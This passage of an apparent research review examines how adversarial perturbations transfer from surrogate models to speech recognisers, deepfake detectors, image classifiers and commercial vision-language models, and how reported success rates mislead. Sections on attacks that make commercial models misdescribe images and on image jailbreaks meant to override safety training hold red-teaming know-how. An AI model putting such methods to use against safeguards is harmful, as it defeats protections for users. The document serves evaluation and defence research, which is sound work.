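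Fang and colleagues give no such breakdown for the online services. In another test with 20 commands and one song, the loudness of the added sound often differed between services for the same command, so they must have counted different examples for different services. A zero-query attacker would not know which example to send.

The audio also fooled every version of OpenAI's Whisper recogniser that they tried, although none of the surrogates was a Whisper model. By contrast, *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) reports that perturbations made on two other speech models, Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT, transferred poorly to Whisper. Whisper interprets each moment using the surrounding words and sound, so clean audio on either side of a three-second altered stretch can help it recover. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026), a different attack made on a small Whisper model transferred to Wav2Vec2, HuBERT and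 other sizes of Whisper.

Fang and colleagues' attack differs from the others in more than its surrogates, because it starts from actual speech, some of which remains audible. Listeners with headphones recognised 23% of the commands after hearing the audio twice. Part of the transfer may therefore come from faint speech that any good recogniser would pick up, rather than from a weakness that the surrogate and victim models share.

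### Deepfake detectors

*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* gives the clearest comparison of surrogate and victim success. Its 60 detectors combine six network designs, two kinds of pretraining (on ordinary photographs or on faces) and five sets of training deepfakes. For each detector, the researchers altered 2,000 fake images, with a budget of 8, to try to make the detector classify them as genuine.

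The two attacks were AutoAttack, a standard bundle of attacks, and CW–EOT, which makes perturbations that still work after small rotations, shifts and added noise. Their success rates were 99.8% and 99.96% on the surrogate, the detector used to make the images, but averaged only 7.2% and 19.5% on the other detectors. Since nearly every image fooled its own surrogate, success there could not help an attacker decide which image to send.

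Similarity between surrogate and victim was more informative, but which similarity mattered most depended on the attack. With AutoAttack, sharing the victim's network design raised success by 22 percentage points and sharing its pretraining raised it by 9. With CW–EOT, sharing the pretraining added 21 points, sharing the deepfakes used in training added 19, and sharing the design added 13. A zero-query attacker could use this only if they knew the victim's design or how it was trained.

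If the attacker could always choose the right surrogate for each image, CW–EOT would succeed 90.0% of the time. The gap between 19.5% and 90.0% is 70.5 points, compared with the 13.5 points available in the CIFAR-10 test of HET with a fixed picture. A score that closed a ninth of the 70.5-point gap would add about as much as HET did in that test.

But the size of the gap doesn't show that a score could close any of it. If each of an image's 59 candidates had an independent 19.5% chance of working, at least one almost certainly would, but no score could identify it in advance. Many of the detectors were also weak. On a mixed test set, they rated a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine image only 75% of the time on average.

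*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (Serrano, Umlil and Thomas, 2026) reports much higher transfer. PGD fooled its own surrogate 99.6% of the time, other detectors trained on the same data 89.8%, and detectors trained on different data 66.7%. Across the two studies, attacks that fooled the surrogate more than 99% of the time fooled victim models between 7% and 90% of the time.

*FoeGlass* (2026) tests fake-speech detectors by searching for synthetic speech that a detector accepts as genuine, instead of perturbing an existing recording. In nearly every comparison, speech found using one detector fooled the others more often than speech generated without detector feedback. Detectors did better against one speech generator when their training data included its output.

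### Commercial vision-language models

A vision-language model takes a picture and a written question and answers in words. Most contain an image encoder, a network that turns the picture into lists of numbers for the language model. Attackers can't inspect the encoders in commercial models, so they use publicly available ones as surrogates, often versions of CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions. They alter a picture until the surrogates represent it much like a chosen target picture. If the attack transfers, the commercial model describes the target's content instead of what a person would see in the altered picture.

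Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, used five surrogates and a budget of 16. They made one altered picture for each of 1,000 source-target pairs and sent it to the victim model without selection. GPT-4o then rated the similarity between the victim's descriptions of the altered and target pictures, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as success.

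The attack succeeded 75.0% of the time on average against six commercial models. In August 2026, it succeeded 66.7% of the time against five newer ones, ranging from 55.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 81.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. These rates depend on the lenient threshold for counting a success. FOA, an earlier attack, reached 29.6% against GPT-5.4 in the same tests, but only 0.6% in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), which used a threshold of 0.9.

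The attack was also not strictly zero-query, because Jia and colleagues tuned several of its settings on the six commercial models. On the 100 pairs used for tuning, the final attack succeeded 85.5% of the time, about ten points more than in the main test. The five newer models were not used for tuning, so the 66.7% success rate on them is a better estimate of what an attacker could expect without feedback.

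Jia and colleagues do not report a success rate on the surrogates, which output numbers rather than descriptions. Running the attack on the surrogates for 400 steps instead of 300 lowered its success rate on all six commercial models.

Other experiments suggest roughly how much an attack's success can fall when the model changes. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), an attack on shopping agents succeeded 82% of the time with a CLIP encoder but between 39% and 52% with three other encoders. *ADVEDM* (2025) describes two attacks whose success fell by about 20% and 30% when the researchers moved from victim models they partly knew to commercial ones.

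A test on a surrogate model can also mislead if it uses different pictures from the real attack. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) describes a single perturbation that an attacker can add to many pictures. The perturbation succeeded against GPT-4o 85.5% of the time on the pictures used to make it and 61.7% of the time on new ones.

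Defences affect transfer between multimodal models, as they do between classifiers. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) kept the language model fixed and changed only the image encoder. Perturbations transferred poorly from an ordinary CLIP encoder to adversarially trained encoders, but better from one adversarially trained encoder to another.

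### Images that worked only on their surrogates

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tried to create images that make a model ignore its safety training. They tested more than 40 open models. Every image worked on the model used to make it but had little or no effect on others, even those with the same image encoder or the same language model.

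An image made using eight models together worked on all eight, even with requests the researchers had not used to make it, but failed on every other model they tested. Success on the eight surrogates therefore did not predict success on other models. An attacker who had held back a ninth model for testing would probably have discovered the failure, but the test could not have helped them choose a better image, because no candidate worked outside the eight.

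The images did transfer between very similar models. Schaeffer and colleagues started four models from identical parameters and gave three of them extra training data. They had another AI model score how harmful and useful the answers were. With an image made on the first model, answers scored about 87.5% on that model and between 40% and 60% on the other three, up from about 15% before the attack. Using eight models closely related to the victim as surrogates raised the score almost to its maximum, except when the victim had gone through a different sequence of training stages.

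*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) argues that Schaeffer and colleagues' images failed to transfer because an image acts on a vision-language model's internal representations, which differ from model to model, whereas text is an input that all the models share. Text attacks did transfer between some of the models on which those images had failed.

Some adversarial images do transfer well, including those made by Jia and colleagues. Their attack only changes what a picture appears to show, which encoders trained on similar pictures may represent in similar ways. Schaeffer and colleagues had a harder task, because they needed one image to change how the language model responded to many different requests. An attacker who measured transfer on the easier task would badly overestimate their chances on the harder one.

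### What more surrogates add

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, made targeted perturbations on up to 64 image classifiers together, with a budget of 8, and tested them on seven others. The success rate roughly followed

success rate = α log T + C

where T is the number of surrogates, and α and C depend on the victim and the target label. Each doubling of T therefore adds about the same number of percentage points. With only a few surrogates, the results varied widely depending on which ones the researchers happened to pick.

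The pattern depends on the attack algorithm. When Liu and colleagues simply averaged the gradients of many classifiers, the gradients increasingly cancelled each other out and the attack stalled. The formula fitted only algorithms designed to reduce this cancellation. It also has to fail eventually, because a success rate can't exceed 100%.

Tests on other victims used far fewer surrogates:

| Victim | One surrogate | Two surrogates | More surrogates |
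|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognisers (Fang and colleagues) | 81.25% | 98.75% | 100% with four |
| GPT-4o (*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*) | 13% or 16% | 41% | 43% with three, 45% with four |
| Safety training of open models (Schaeffer and colleagues) | Little or none | Not tested on unrelated models | Little or none with eight |

The speech figures again count a command as a success if any example worked, which raises them towards 100%. Against GPT-4o, going from one surrogate to two added at least 25 percentage points, while going from two to four added only 4. The logarithmic formula predicts equal gains from each doubling.

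Using every surrogate at every step also takes a lot of computation. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) found that using more CLIP encoders as surrogates improved transfer to nine other encoders, but its method uses only a selected few at each step. Using 4 of 16 encoders, for example, cuts the computation to about a quarter.

### Has anyone tested choosing by estimated success?

None of the studies in this section compares a candidate chosen by its estimated success with one chosen at random. The deepfake attack by Korgialas and colleagues does use surrogates to choose which version to send, and *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) proposes a similar rule for text. The rule accepts a reworded sentence if it fools at least half of the surrogates, on the assumption that fooling more of them makes transfer more likely.

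Jia and colleagues tested one possible predictor of attack success, the CLIP similarity between the original source and target images. Successful attacks had a higher average similarity than failed ones on all 12 models in the main test, but the difference was tiny (0.475 versus 0.466 for the commercial models). Like the single-surrogate scores that Levy and colleagues tested, this similarity is calculated without the finished adversarial image.

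Liu and colleagues' results contain better evidence that an estimate could work, although they did not analyse them this way. They used 12 CLIP encoders to make pictures that vision-language models would describe as containing a cat, ship, bird, deer or car. They tested the same pictures on three open models, which an attacker could download and use for scoring, and on six commercial ones. These are the average success rates with a budget of 8, calculated here from the published table:

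| Target | Three open models | Six commercial models |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 50% | 59% |
| Ship | 47% | 53% |
| Bird | 45% | 52% |
| Deer | 40% | 40% |
| Car | 19% | 22% |

The order is the same in both columns. An attacker free to choose the target could have measured these rates on the open models, picked "cat" and succeeded against the commercial models 59% of the time, compared with 45% for a random target. This works much like a PSPM with a single row. With a budget of 16, the same choice would have raised the success rate from 82% to 96%.

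Much of the gain comes from avoiding "car" as a target. Among the other four targets, choosing "cat" adds only 8 points. The comparison covers only five targets and 100 source pictures, and it counts any description that mentions the target as a success.

An attacker with a fixed source and target has no comparable evidence. They could expect roughly the 66.7% average for the newer commercial models by sending one picture without choosing. If a second picture made on the same surrogates nearly always had the same outcome as the first, as PGD runs on a single surrogate often did, scoring the two would add almost nothing. Jia and colleagues made only one picture per source-target pair, so we can't tell from their results how often two attempts would differ.

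## Why are success rates from different threat settings hard to compare?

When Cai and colleagues attacked the FoveaBox detector with a budget of 50, ZQA-PSPM succeeded on 56.8% of the test photographs. When Levy and colleagues altered ImageNet pictures on a ResNet-18 and ranked them by HET, 95.1% of the top-ranked pictures fooled a Swin transformer. Both attackers worked without feedback and sent each picture once. The ranking attack looks far better, but the two percentages measure different things:

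| | Cai and colleagues | Levy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Picture | A scene with two to six objects | A picture with one label |
| Goal | A label chosen in advance for the main object, in a list that passes the context check | Any wrong label |
| Budget | 10 to 50 | 1 or 4 |
| Pictures the attacker sends | Every test photograph | The top-ranked 5%, 10% or 20% |
| Pictures left out of the count | None | Those mislabelled before the attack, and those ranked too low to send |
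| Surrogate's training data and labels | Same as the victim's | Same as the victim's |

Neither percentage reflects what a failure would cost the attacker.

### Which result is harder to achieve?

The choice of pictures makes the largest difference. Cai and colleagues' attacker has to alter every picture, including the difficult ones, while the 95.1% covers only the top-ranked 5%. Over all the pictures, the attack that reached 95.1% fooled the Swin transformer 19.6% of the time, which is the figure to compare with Cai and colleagues' 56.8%. Given 1,000 test pictures, their attacker would send all of them and succeed with about 568, while the attacker with the ranking would send 50 and succeed with about 48.

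Someone attacking a detector might succeed much more often if they could also choose among scenes. The attack worked on 56.8% of the scenes, so an attacker who ranked them perfectly and sent only the top half would have a 100% success rate. Nobody has tested how close ranking by a real score would come to that rate.

The goals differ too. An untargeted attack on an ImageNet classifier succeeds if the victim gives any of 999 wrong labels. The attack on VOC scenes succeeds only if the main object gets one particular label out of 20 and the other detected objects get labels consistent with it.

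The budget works the other way, because 50 is more than twelve times as large as 4. To judge whether the larger budget makes up for the harder goal, it helps to have an experiment that varies both. Hanrui Wang and colleagues ran one in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*. They made perturbations on an undefended ResNet-50 with seven attacks and tested them on three other undefended classifiers. These are the average success rates for plain PGD and two attacks designed to transfer:

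| Attack | Untargeted, budget 16 | Untargeted, budget 4 | Targeted, budget 16 | Targeted, budget 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MEF | 49.4% | 8.6% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| OPS | 71.9% | 14.3% | 11.7% | 0.3% |

For all seven attacks, the targeted version succeeded less often than the untargeted version, even with four times the budget (16 instead of 4).

However, these targeted rates are low partly because the researchers used ten steps for both targeted and untargeted attacks. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Xiaosen Wang and colleagues allowed 300 steps for targeted attacks. One of their attacks, L2T, made a Swin transformer give the chosen label 84.3% of the time, also with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16.

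The 56.8% was probably harder to achieve, since Levy and colleagues' rate depends so heavily on the choice of pictures. But a budget of 50 is well beyond any tested in either group of classifier experiments, and nobody has run the two methods in the same setting.

### One experiment, three success rates

Researchers also divide by different numbers. Suppose an attacker alters 100 pictures. The victim already mislabels 20 of the originals. Of the other 80 pictures, 40 fool the surrogate after the attack, and 24 of those 40 also fool the victim. No other picture turns a correct answer into a wrong one. (All these numbers are invented.)

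| Pictures counted | Number | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures | 100 | 24 | 24% |
| Pictures the victim labelled correctly before the attack | 80 | 24 | 30% |
| Those that also fooled the surrogate | 40 | 24 | 60% |

All three rates are correct, but they measure different things. The 24% is the share of pictures in a collection that an attacker can expect to be usable. The 30% is how often the attack turns a correct answer into a wrong one, and the 60% is how often success on the surrogate carries over to the victim.

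The success rate also depends on what counts as a success. If the victim also mislabels the altered versions of the 20 pictures it got wrong at the start, counting every wrong label gives a rate of 44%. Requiring only one of several attempts to work, as Fang and colleagues did with speech commands, gives an even higher rate.

Published experiments calculate success rates over different sets of pictures. Cai and colleagues divide by all 500 test photographs. Levy and colleagues first remove the pictures that were mislabelled before the attack. Hanrui Wang and colleagues use 500 pictures that every surrogate and victim in the comparison labelled correctly. This keeps errors unrelated to the attack out of the count, but pictures that every model gets right are probably harder to attack than average, since Ozbulak and colleagues found that transfers succeeded more often when models had low confidence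 in the original.

Xiaosen Wang and colleagues count any wrong label on the altered picture as a success. This seems to matter a great deal when the attacked model is defended. The GRA attack succeeded about six times as often as the plain ten-step attack against their undefended vision transformer, but against an adversarially trained model GRA succeeded 49.7% of the time and the plain attack 39.7%. The weaker attack probably did so well because the defended model mislabels well over a third of these pictures without any attack.

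The targeted results support this explanation, because an ordinary mistake rarely produces the label the attacker wants. In one comparison of nine targeted attacks, eight succeeded against the adversarially trained model at most 0.2% of the time. The ninth, OPS, is listed at 45.2%, which is so much higher than the others that it may be an untargeted rate entered by mistake.

Hanrui Wang and colleagues also use a normalised rate, to avoid calling a perturbation a poor traveller when the victim is simply hard to fool:

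normalised rate = success of the transferred attack / success of the same attack made directly on the victim

The normalised rate is an attack's success rate after transfer divided by its success rate with full access to the victim, so rates of 10% and 20% give 50%. This helps when comparing victims but can mislead when comparing attacks. With a defended Swin transformer as the surrogate and a defended ViT as the victim, PGD transferred 13.6% of the time and OPS 13.8%. When run directly on the ViT, PGD succeeded 42.0% of the time and OPS 17.4%. The normalised rates calculated from those figures are 32% for PGD and 79% for OPS, so OPS looks more than twice as good, but only because it is worse at attacking the ViT directly.

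### Knowledge the attacker isn't supposed to have

Black-box experiments often give the attacker useful information that isn't mentioned in the paper. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) lists 18 earlier attacks and finds that in nearly all of them the surrogate and the victim shared training data and labels. A real attacker might not know the victim's training data or how many labels the victim has.

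To see how much this helps, they collected about two million pictures from Flickr and Google and trained surrogates on some of them, using two, 14 or about 25 classes. They then trained a network to produce perturbations that fooled these surrogates, and tested the perturbations on three standard ImageNet classifiers. For comparison, they repeated the attack with surrogates trained on ImageNet, which shared the three classifiers' training data and all 1,000 classes. The table shows how far the three classifiers' accuracy fell, in percentage points.

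| Surrogates | Separate data, about 25 classes | Shared data, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet, DenseNet and one ResNet | 53.9 | 57.8 |
| MobileNet, DenseNet and two VGGs | 57.1 | 67.5 |
| MobileNet, DenseNet and two ResNets | 58.1 | 71.9 |

Success rates were 4 to 14 points higher when the surrogate and victim shared training data and classes. Jalwana and colleagues conclude that earlier studies overestimated transfer. Some overestimation is plausible, but the comparison changes more than the attacker's knowledge. The ImageNet surrogates also learned from far more images, so they may simply be better models. A cleaner test would train the surrogate and the victim on separate halves of one dataset, as Demontis and colleagues did with handwritten digits.

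The number of classes had a larger effect in some cases. With the three surrogates in the top row, the accuracy drop rose from 33.6 points when the surrogates had two classes to 40.3 with 14 classes and 53.9 with about 25. But with the four surrogates in the bottom row, the accuracy drop shrank from 61.0 points with 14 classes to 58.1 with about 25.

The victim's number of classes also affects the comparison. When Jalwana and colleagues reversed the experiment and attacked their own classifiers, average accuracy fell by 31 points for two-class victims, 38 for 14 classes and 50 for about 25. They conclude that two-class models are more robust, but part of the difference may come from chance accuracy. A victim that has to guess will still be right half the time with two classes, but only 4% of the time with 25. The same caution applies when comparing deepfake detectors, which give one of two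 answers, with ImageNet classifiers.

The 56.8% and 95.1% success rates are probably too high for an attacker without matching data and labels. Subtracting 4 or 14 points from them would be wrong, though, because those gaps were measured with a different attack on different victim models.

Even a deliberately strict experiment can give the attacker helpful knowledge. Hanrui Wang and colleagues tested purifiers, programs that try to remove a perturbation before the picture reaches the classifier. Perturbations made with one purifier got past eight others 80.4% of the time on average, with a budget of only 4. However, the surrogate and the victim used the same ResNet-50 behind the purifier. The researchers chose this setup to isolate the effect of changing the purifier, and they point out that transfer was still poor when they used a weak purifier as the surrogate. This is a fair way to study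 purifiers, but an attacker who doesn't have the victim's classifier shouldn't expect an 80.4% success rate.

Other knowledge, such as the victim's design, can be of little use to an attacker who doesn't know the defence. Hanrui Wang and colleagues gave the attacker the victim's exact design, ResNet-50, but defended only the victim. With a perturbation budget of 4, none of the seven attacks succeeded more than 2.2% of the time.

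### How a permissive test can mislead

Researchers usually compare transfer attacks in an untargeted setting with a perturbation budget of 16. Hanrui Wang and colleagues argue that this setting is too permissive, because a change that large can damage the image enough to confuse many models, even if they share no weakness.

Changing the surrogate can greatly increase an attack's success rate. Plain PGD succeeded 6.2% of the time on average with an undefended ResNet-50 as the surrogate. With an adversarially trained Swin transformer, it succeeded 78.5% of the time against undefended victims, a higher rate than the best specialised attack achieved with ResNet-50. Switching the surrogate for OPS from ResNet-50 to an undefended ConvNeXt raised its success rate from 71.9% to 95.5%. A researcher who compared a new attack using one surrogate with an old attack using another could credit the new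 attack with an improvement that came from the surrogate.

This clearly shows that the surrogate matters, but is weaker evidence that damage to the picture explains the high rates. PGD had the same budget of 16 on both surrogates and hardly ever transferred from ResNet-50, so large changes alone are not enough for transfer. Perturbations from defended models may do more visible damage than others of the same size, or they may exploit weaknesses that many models share. Testing equally large perturbations with their patterns scrambled would help to distinguish these explanations.

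Two attacks with the same budget can also differ in how much they change an image in total, because the budget limits only the largest change to any pixel value. A one-step attack typically moves every value by the full 16, while another attack may move most values by much less. Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, found that the overall length of a perturbation was much more strongly related to transfer than its largest single change. Perturbations with a large maximum but a small overall length could transfer poorly.

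### Sorting attacks by what the attacker has

Suya and colleagues designed their survey around this problem. Earlier surveys grouped attacks by method and compared their reported success rates, even when the attackers had different resources. The new taxonomy has four dimensions: query access, how much detail each query returns, how closely the attacker's data match the victim's, and how much data the attacker has. They also note whether the attacker can download pretrained models, which can make up for having little data.

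Researchers can use the taxonomy to check whether a new attack was compared fairly with an older one. In one case, researchers reported that their attack beat an older one, but the older attack had used fewer resources than the setting allowed. When Suya and colleagues gave the older attack surrogate models as well, the claim no longer held. Cai and colleagues' comparison with a few-query attacker has a similar flaw, because that attacker didn't have the PSPM.

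A low success rate may mean that few researchers have studied a threat setting, rather than that the setting is hard for attackers. An attacker who sees the confidence scores for the top few labels should do at least as well as one who sees only the winning label, because the attacker can ignore the extra scores. Suya and colleagues adapted existing methods to the setting with top scores and set a new record there, but still did worse than the best label-only attacks, which researchers have worked on much more.

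Researchers compare transfer attacks by giving each the same number of steps, but Suya and colleagues point out that a step can take much longer in one attack than in another. An attacker preparing a single attempt is limited by time rather than by steps. When Suya and colleagues gave the attacks equal time, some ran for more steps and reached higher success rates. A fair comparison with an attack that uses the PSPM would have to include the time spent building the table.

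Two success rates may not be comparable even when the attackers have the same resources. Cai and colleagues and Levy and colleagues belong in the same part of the taxonomy because both assume no queries and plenty of data that match the victim's. The differences that separate 56.8% from 95.1%, including the goal, the budget, the choice of pictures and the denominator, all fall outside the taxonomy's four dimensions.

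### What changes when everyone uses the same settings

Xiaosen Wang and colleagues ran more than a hundred attacks themselves, using the same images and budget and, for most attacks, the same surrogate. Some newer methods did not beat older ones. Adding momentum to the ten-step attack, an idea from 2018, gave an average success rate of 38.3% over 13 models, while three later gradient-based methods, AI-FGTM, VA-I-FGSM and I-FGS²M, averaged between 31.4% and 36.3%.

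The results for attacks on groups of surrogates are similar. The published averages include the four surrogates themselves, on which nearly every attack works. Leaving those out gives the following averages over nine victims, calculated from the published table:

| Attack on a group of surrogates | Average over nine victims |
|---|---|
| Simple averaging | 52.2% |
| MBA | 63.0% |
| AdaEA | 52.6% |
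| SMER | 51.7% |
| SVRE | 51.4% |
| LGV | 44.4% |
| CWA | 43.2% |
| Ghost Networks | 30.1% |

Only MBA, which draws many variants of each surrogate, clearly beat simple averaging. AdaEA, SMER and SVRE were all within one percentage point of simple averaging, so there is little reason to rank them on a test of 1,000 images.

Even this comparison may not be perfectly equal. Ghost Networks fooled Inception-v3 only 51.6% of the time, although Inception-v3 was supposedly one of its surrogates. Simple averaging fooled it 99.5% of the time. The Ghost Networks perturbations may have come from a single model, in which case the method would have used fewer surrogates than the others.

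A common test also can't settle which attack is best in general. Xiaosen Wang and colleagues warn against ranking methods from different families, because an attacker can combine them, for instance by smoothing the gradient and transforming the picture in the same attack. They point to several details that make published rates drift apart:

- Newer versions of standard ResNets are harder to fool than older ones with the same name, because their developers trained them with more heavily altered pictures.
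- Some researchers test perturbations at full numerical precision instead of saving them as image files first.
- Some attacks get their higher rates by computing many more gradients per step.

The first of these means that two papers can both name "ResNet-50" as the victim and attack different models.

### Tests on commercial services

Even when tests on public models use the same settings, the victim is still much like the surrogate. Mao and colleagues instead tested four commercial image-recognition services. For each of two tasks, object recognition and gender classification, they perturbed 200 photographs using 180 combinations of surrogate, training method and attack.

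Mao and colleagues first had to decide what counted as success. Amazon's service labeled a photograph of a baseball "Sports" with 91.7% confidence, "Sphere" with 86.7% and "Baseball" with 78.9%. This answer is reasonable, but it would be wrong if only the top label counted. The services also had much larger label sets than the surrogates. The researchers went through the services' answers by hand and decided which labels matched each class.

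They ignored labels with a confidence below 50% for Amazon and Google. For Alibaba and Baidu they used 10%, because these two often gave correct labels low scores. The threshold affects the success rate, since an attack that lowers the confidence of every correct label to 45% succeeds under the 50% rule but fails under the 10% rule.

Mao and colleagues then measured two rates. An attack caused a misclassification if no correct label remained above the threshold, and it produced a match if the surrogate's wrong label appeared. Because a service can return several labels, one picture can do both or only one. These are the averages for object recognition over all the settings with a ResNet surrogate:

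| Service | Misclassification | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 23.2% | 10.0% |
| Baidu Cloud | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Aliyun (Alibaba) | 6.4% | 9.7% |

Aliyun had the lowest misclassification rate but almost the highest match rate, while Baidu had the second-highest misclassification rate and the lowest match rate. Which service looks safer therefore depends on the attacker's goal. Mao and colleagues warn against ranking the services in general from these numbers, because the tests covered only ten object classes and relied on matches made by hand.

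The match rate is also easier to achieve than the detector experiments' targeted success rate. Mao and colleagues took whatever wrong label the surrogate gave as the target, even if the attack had not aimed for it, while Cai and colleagues fixed the target before making the perturbation.

The averages include poor choices of surrogate and attack, so they reflect the success of an attacker who picks a setting at random. A better-informed attacker could do better. The one-step attack caused misclassification about 7 percentage points more often than PGD, which agrees with the laboratory results. Other laboratory findings did not hold. Demontis and colleagues had found simpler surrogates better, but Mao and colleagues found no consistent benefit from them, and no single network design was clearly best. The two studies also measured complexity differently, Mao and colleagues by the number of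 layers and parameters, and Demontis and colleagues by the behaviour of the model's loss.

Those services date from 2022 or earlier. In 2026, Jia and colleagues reached a higher rate, 66.7%, against newer commercial models, but with a different attack, kind of victim and definition of success. These rates can't be compared either, so the higher one doesn't show that commercial models have become easier to fool.

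### What a comparable report would include

A few sentences could give most of the information needed to compare the FoveaBox result with others. Perturbations made on Faster R-CNN, with a budget of 50, gave the main object a label chosen in advance and passed the context check on 284 of 500 photographs. The attacker sent each photograph once, got no feedback and could not skip any. The surrogate and the victim had the same training photographs, labels and model of context.

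Readers still need to know how often FoveaBox detected the main object correctly before the attack, whether the researchers saved the altered pictures as ordinary files, and how long the preparation took, including the 380 experiments behind the PSPM. If failures have consequences, the report should also say how many failed attempts the defender would see for each success.

Researchers could avoid most disputes about denominators by publishing one line of results per picture. Each line would give the victim model's prediction before and after the attack, the surrogate's prediction and any score used for ranking. Readers could then calculate all three rates in the invented example and the success rate among the top-ranked pictures. They could also use the same file to see which pictures two attacks both succeeded on, and make the paired comparison that the published PSPM results don't permit.

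Defenders could also follow Levy and colleagues' recommendation to report the success rate among the top-ranked examples instead of the average, without using the model under test to rank them.

In the chest X-ray results, a hospital that chose a Swin transformer over an EfficientNet for its lower average attack success rate would be no safer against an attacker who selects the easiest scans. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, PGD fooled the EfficientNet 43.6% of the time and the Swin transformer 28.7% of the time. Among the top-ranked 5% of scans, the rates were 93.3% for the EfficientNet and 93.7% for the Swin transformer.

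The success rate for top-ranked pictures depends on how many pictures the attacker can choose from, what share of them the attacker sends, and how good the scoring models are. A defender who ranks with poor scoring models will get a low rate that makes the target model look safer than it is. To check for this, the defender can also sort the pictures by whether they fooled the target model, which gives the highest rate any ranking could reach.

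A defender worried about tampering with one particular patient's scan needs a different test. They should make many perturbations of every scan, keep the highest-scoring one for each scan, and report the average success rate across patients.
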